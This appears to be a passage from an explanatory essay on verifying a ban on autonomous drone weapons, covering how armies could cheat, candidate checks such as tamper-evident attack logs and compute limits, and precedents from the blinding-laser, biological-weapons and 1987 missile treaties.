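Cheating would be fairly easy. Suppose inspectors visit a depot with 10,000 armed drones, each of which waits for an operator's approval before it attacks. If 1 percent of them secretly carried a different program, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But even if they found none, the army could install an update that night that approves every attack automatically after two seconds, without changing how the drones look.

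An army might not have to hide the new software. It could keep a legal version in service and store the illegal one for wartime, when the inspectors would have left anyway. Many drones already have software that takes over for the last part of the flight, so a government could describe almost any intermediate step as improved guidance.

Proposed checks therefore look for evidence other than the program itself.

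| Check | What it would limit | What inspectors could see | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack logs | Decisions by machine | Who approved an attack, and how quickly | Let software enter the approvals |
| Software inspections | Decisions by machine and selection of individuals | The program on the day of the visit | Install another one later |
| Limits on numbers | The size of an attack | Factories, depots and large launchers | Arm civilian drones |
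| Limits on range | Worldwide reach | Test flights, long-range missiles and their launchers | Carry short-range drones close to the target |
| Limits on computing hardware | Direction by a very capable AI | Large data centers and sales of advanced chips | Hide smaller centers or rent capacity abroad |

Logs are the most direct way to check how a weapon was used. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon should record the operator's commands and the data behind them. The army would keep the records secret but give a treaty organization a short code calculated from each one. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would have to produce the record, and investigators could use the code to detect any change made since the day of the attack. They could examine a few suspicious strikes without learning how the whole system works.

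The code proves that nobody changed the record, but not that a human made the decision. Accurate logs would still show how long each review took. To fake careful reviews of thousands of attacks a day, an army would have to invent hundreds of officers, and an investigator might ask to interview any of them.

Limits on computing hardware are better suited to controlling superintelligence than small autonomous weapons. The data centers that train the most advanced models use hundreds of megawatts, so they are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the chips. This could help governments detect an attempt to build a superintelligence, or notice that an army was running one. But a drone that recognizes faces needs only a cheap chip like those in phones, which such limits would not cover.

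### What past bans suggest

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which members of the same convention adopted in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and the ban has held for three decades without inspections.

The ban on blinding laser weapons is an encouraging example but an unusually easy one. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. A breach would also be visible, since doctors would see soldiers with similar permanent eye injuries. Autonomy offers a much larger advantage, especially where jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, and wounds wouldn't reveal a breach because autonomous and piloted drones cause the same ones.

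When a weapon is useful and easy to conceal, a promise without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the program's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Inspections worked much better for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and each country sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Even that treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. But the Americans had detected the missile partly by observing its test flights, and they could hardly have detected a software update that way.

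This suggests writing rules about physical objects wherever possible. Inspectors can check that an army stores its small drones without explosives or batteries, and that crews must fit these by hand, but they cannot easily check that a person will approve each attack. An army could break the storage rule, but arming a million drones would take many people a long time, and other governments might notice. The rule would work poorly during a war, when armies need their drones ready, and it would not apply to missiles that soldiers keep loaded.

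Governments have a selfish reason to want a ban on drones that hunt individuals, which they did not have for landmines. Landmines kill mainly soldiers and farmers, but the first targets of these drones would probably be presidents, ministers and generals. A leader who doubts that his own capital can be protected from them may prefer that no country has them, even if he cannot be certain that every rival complies.
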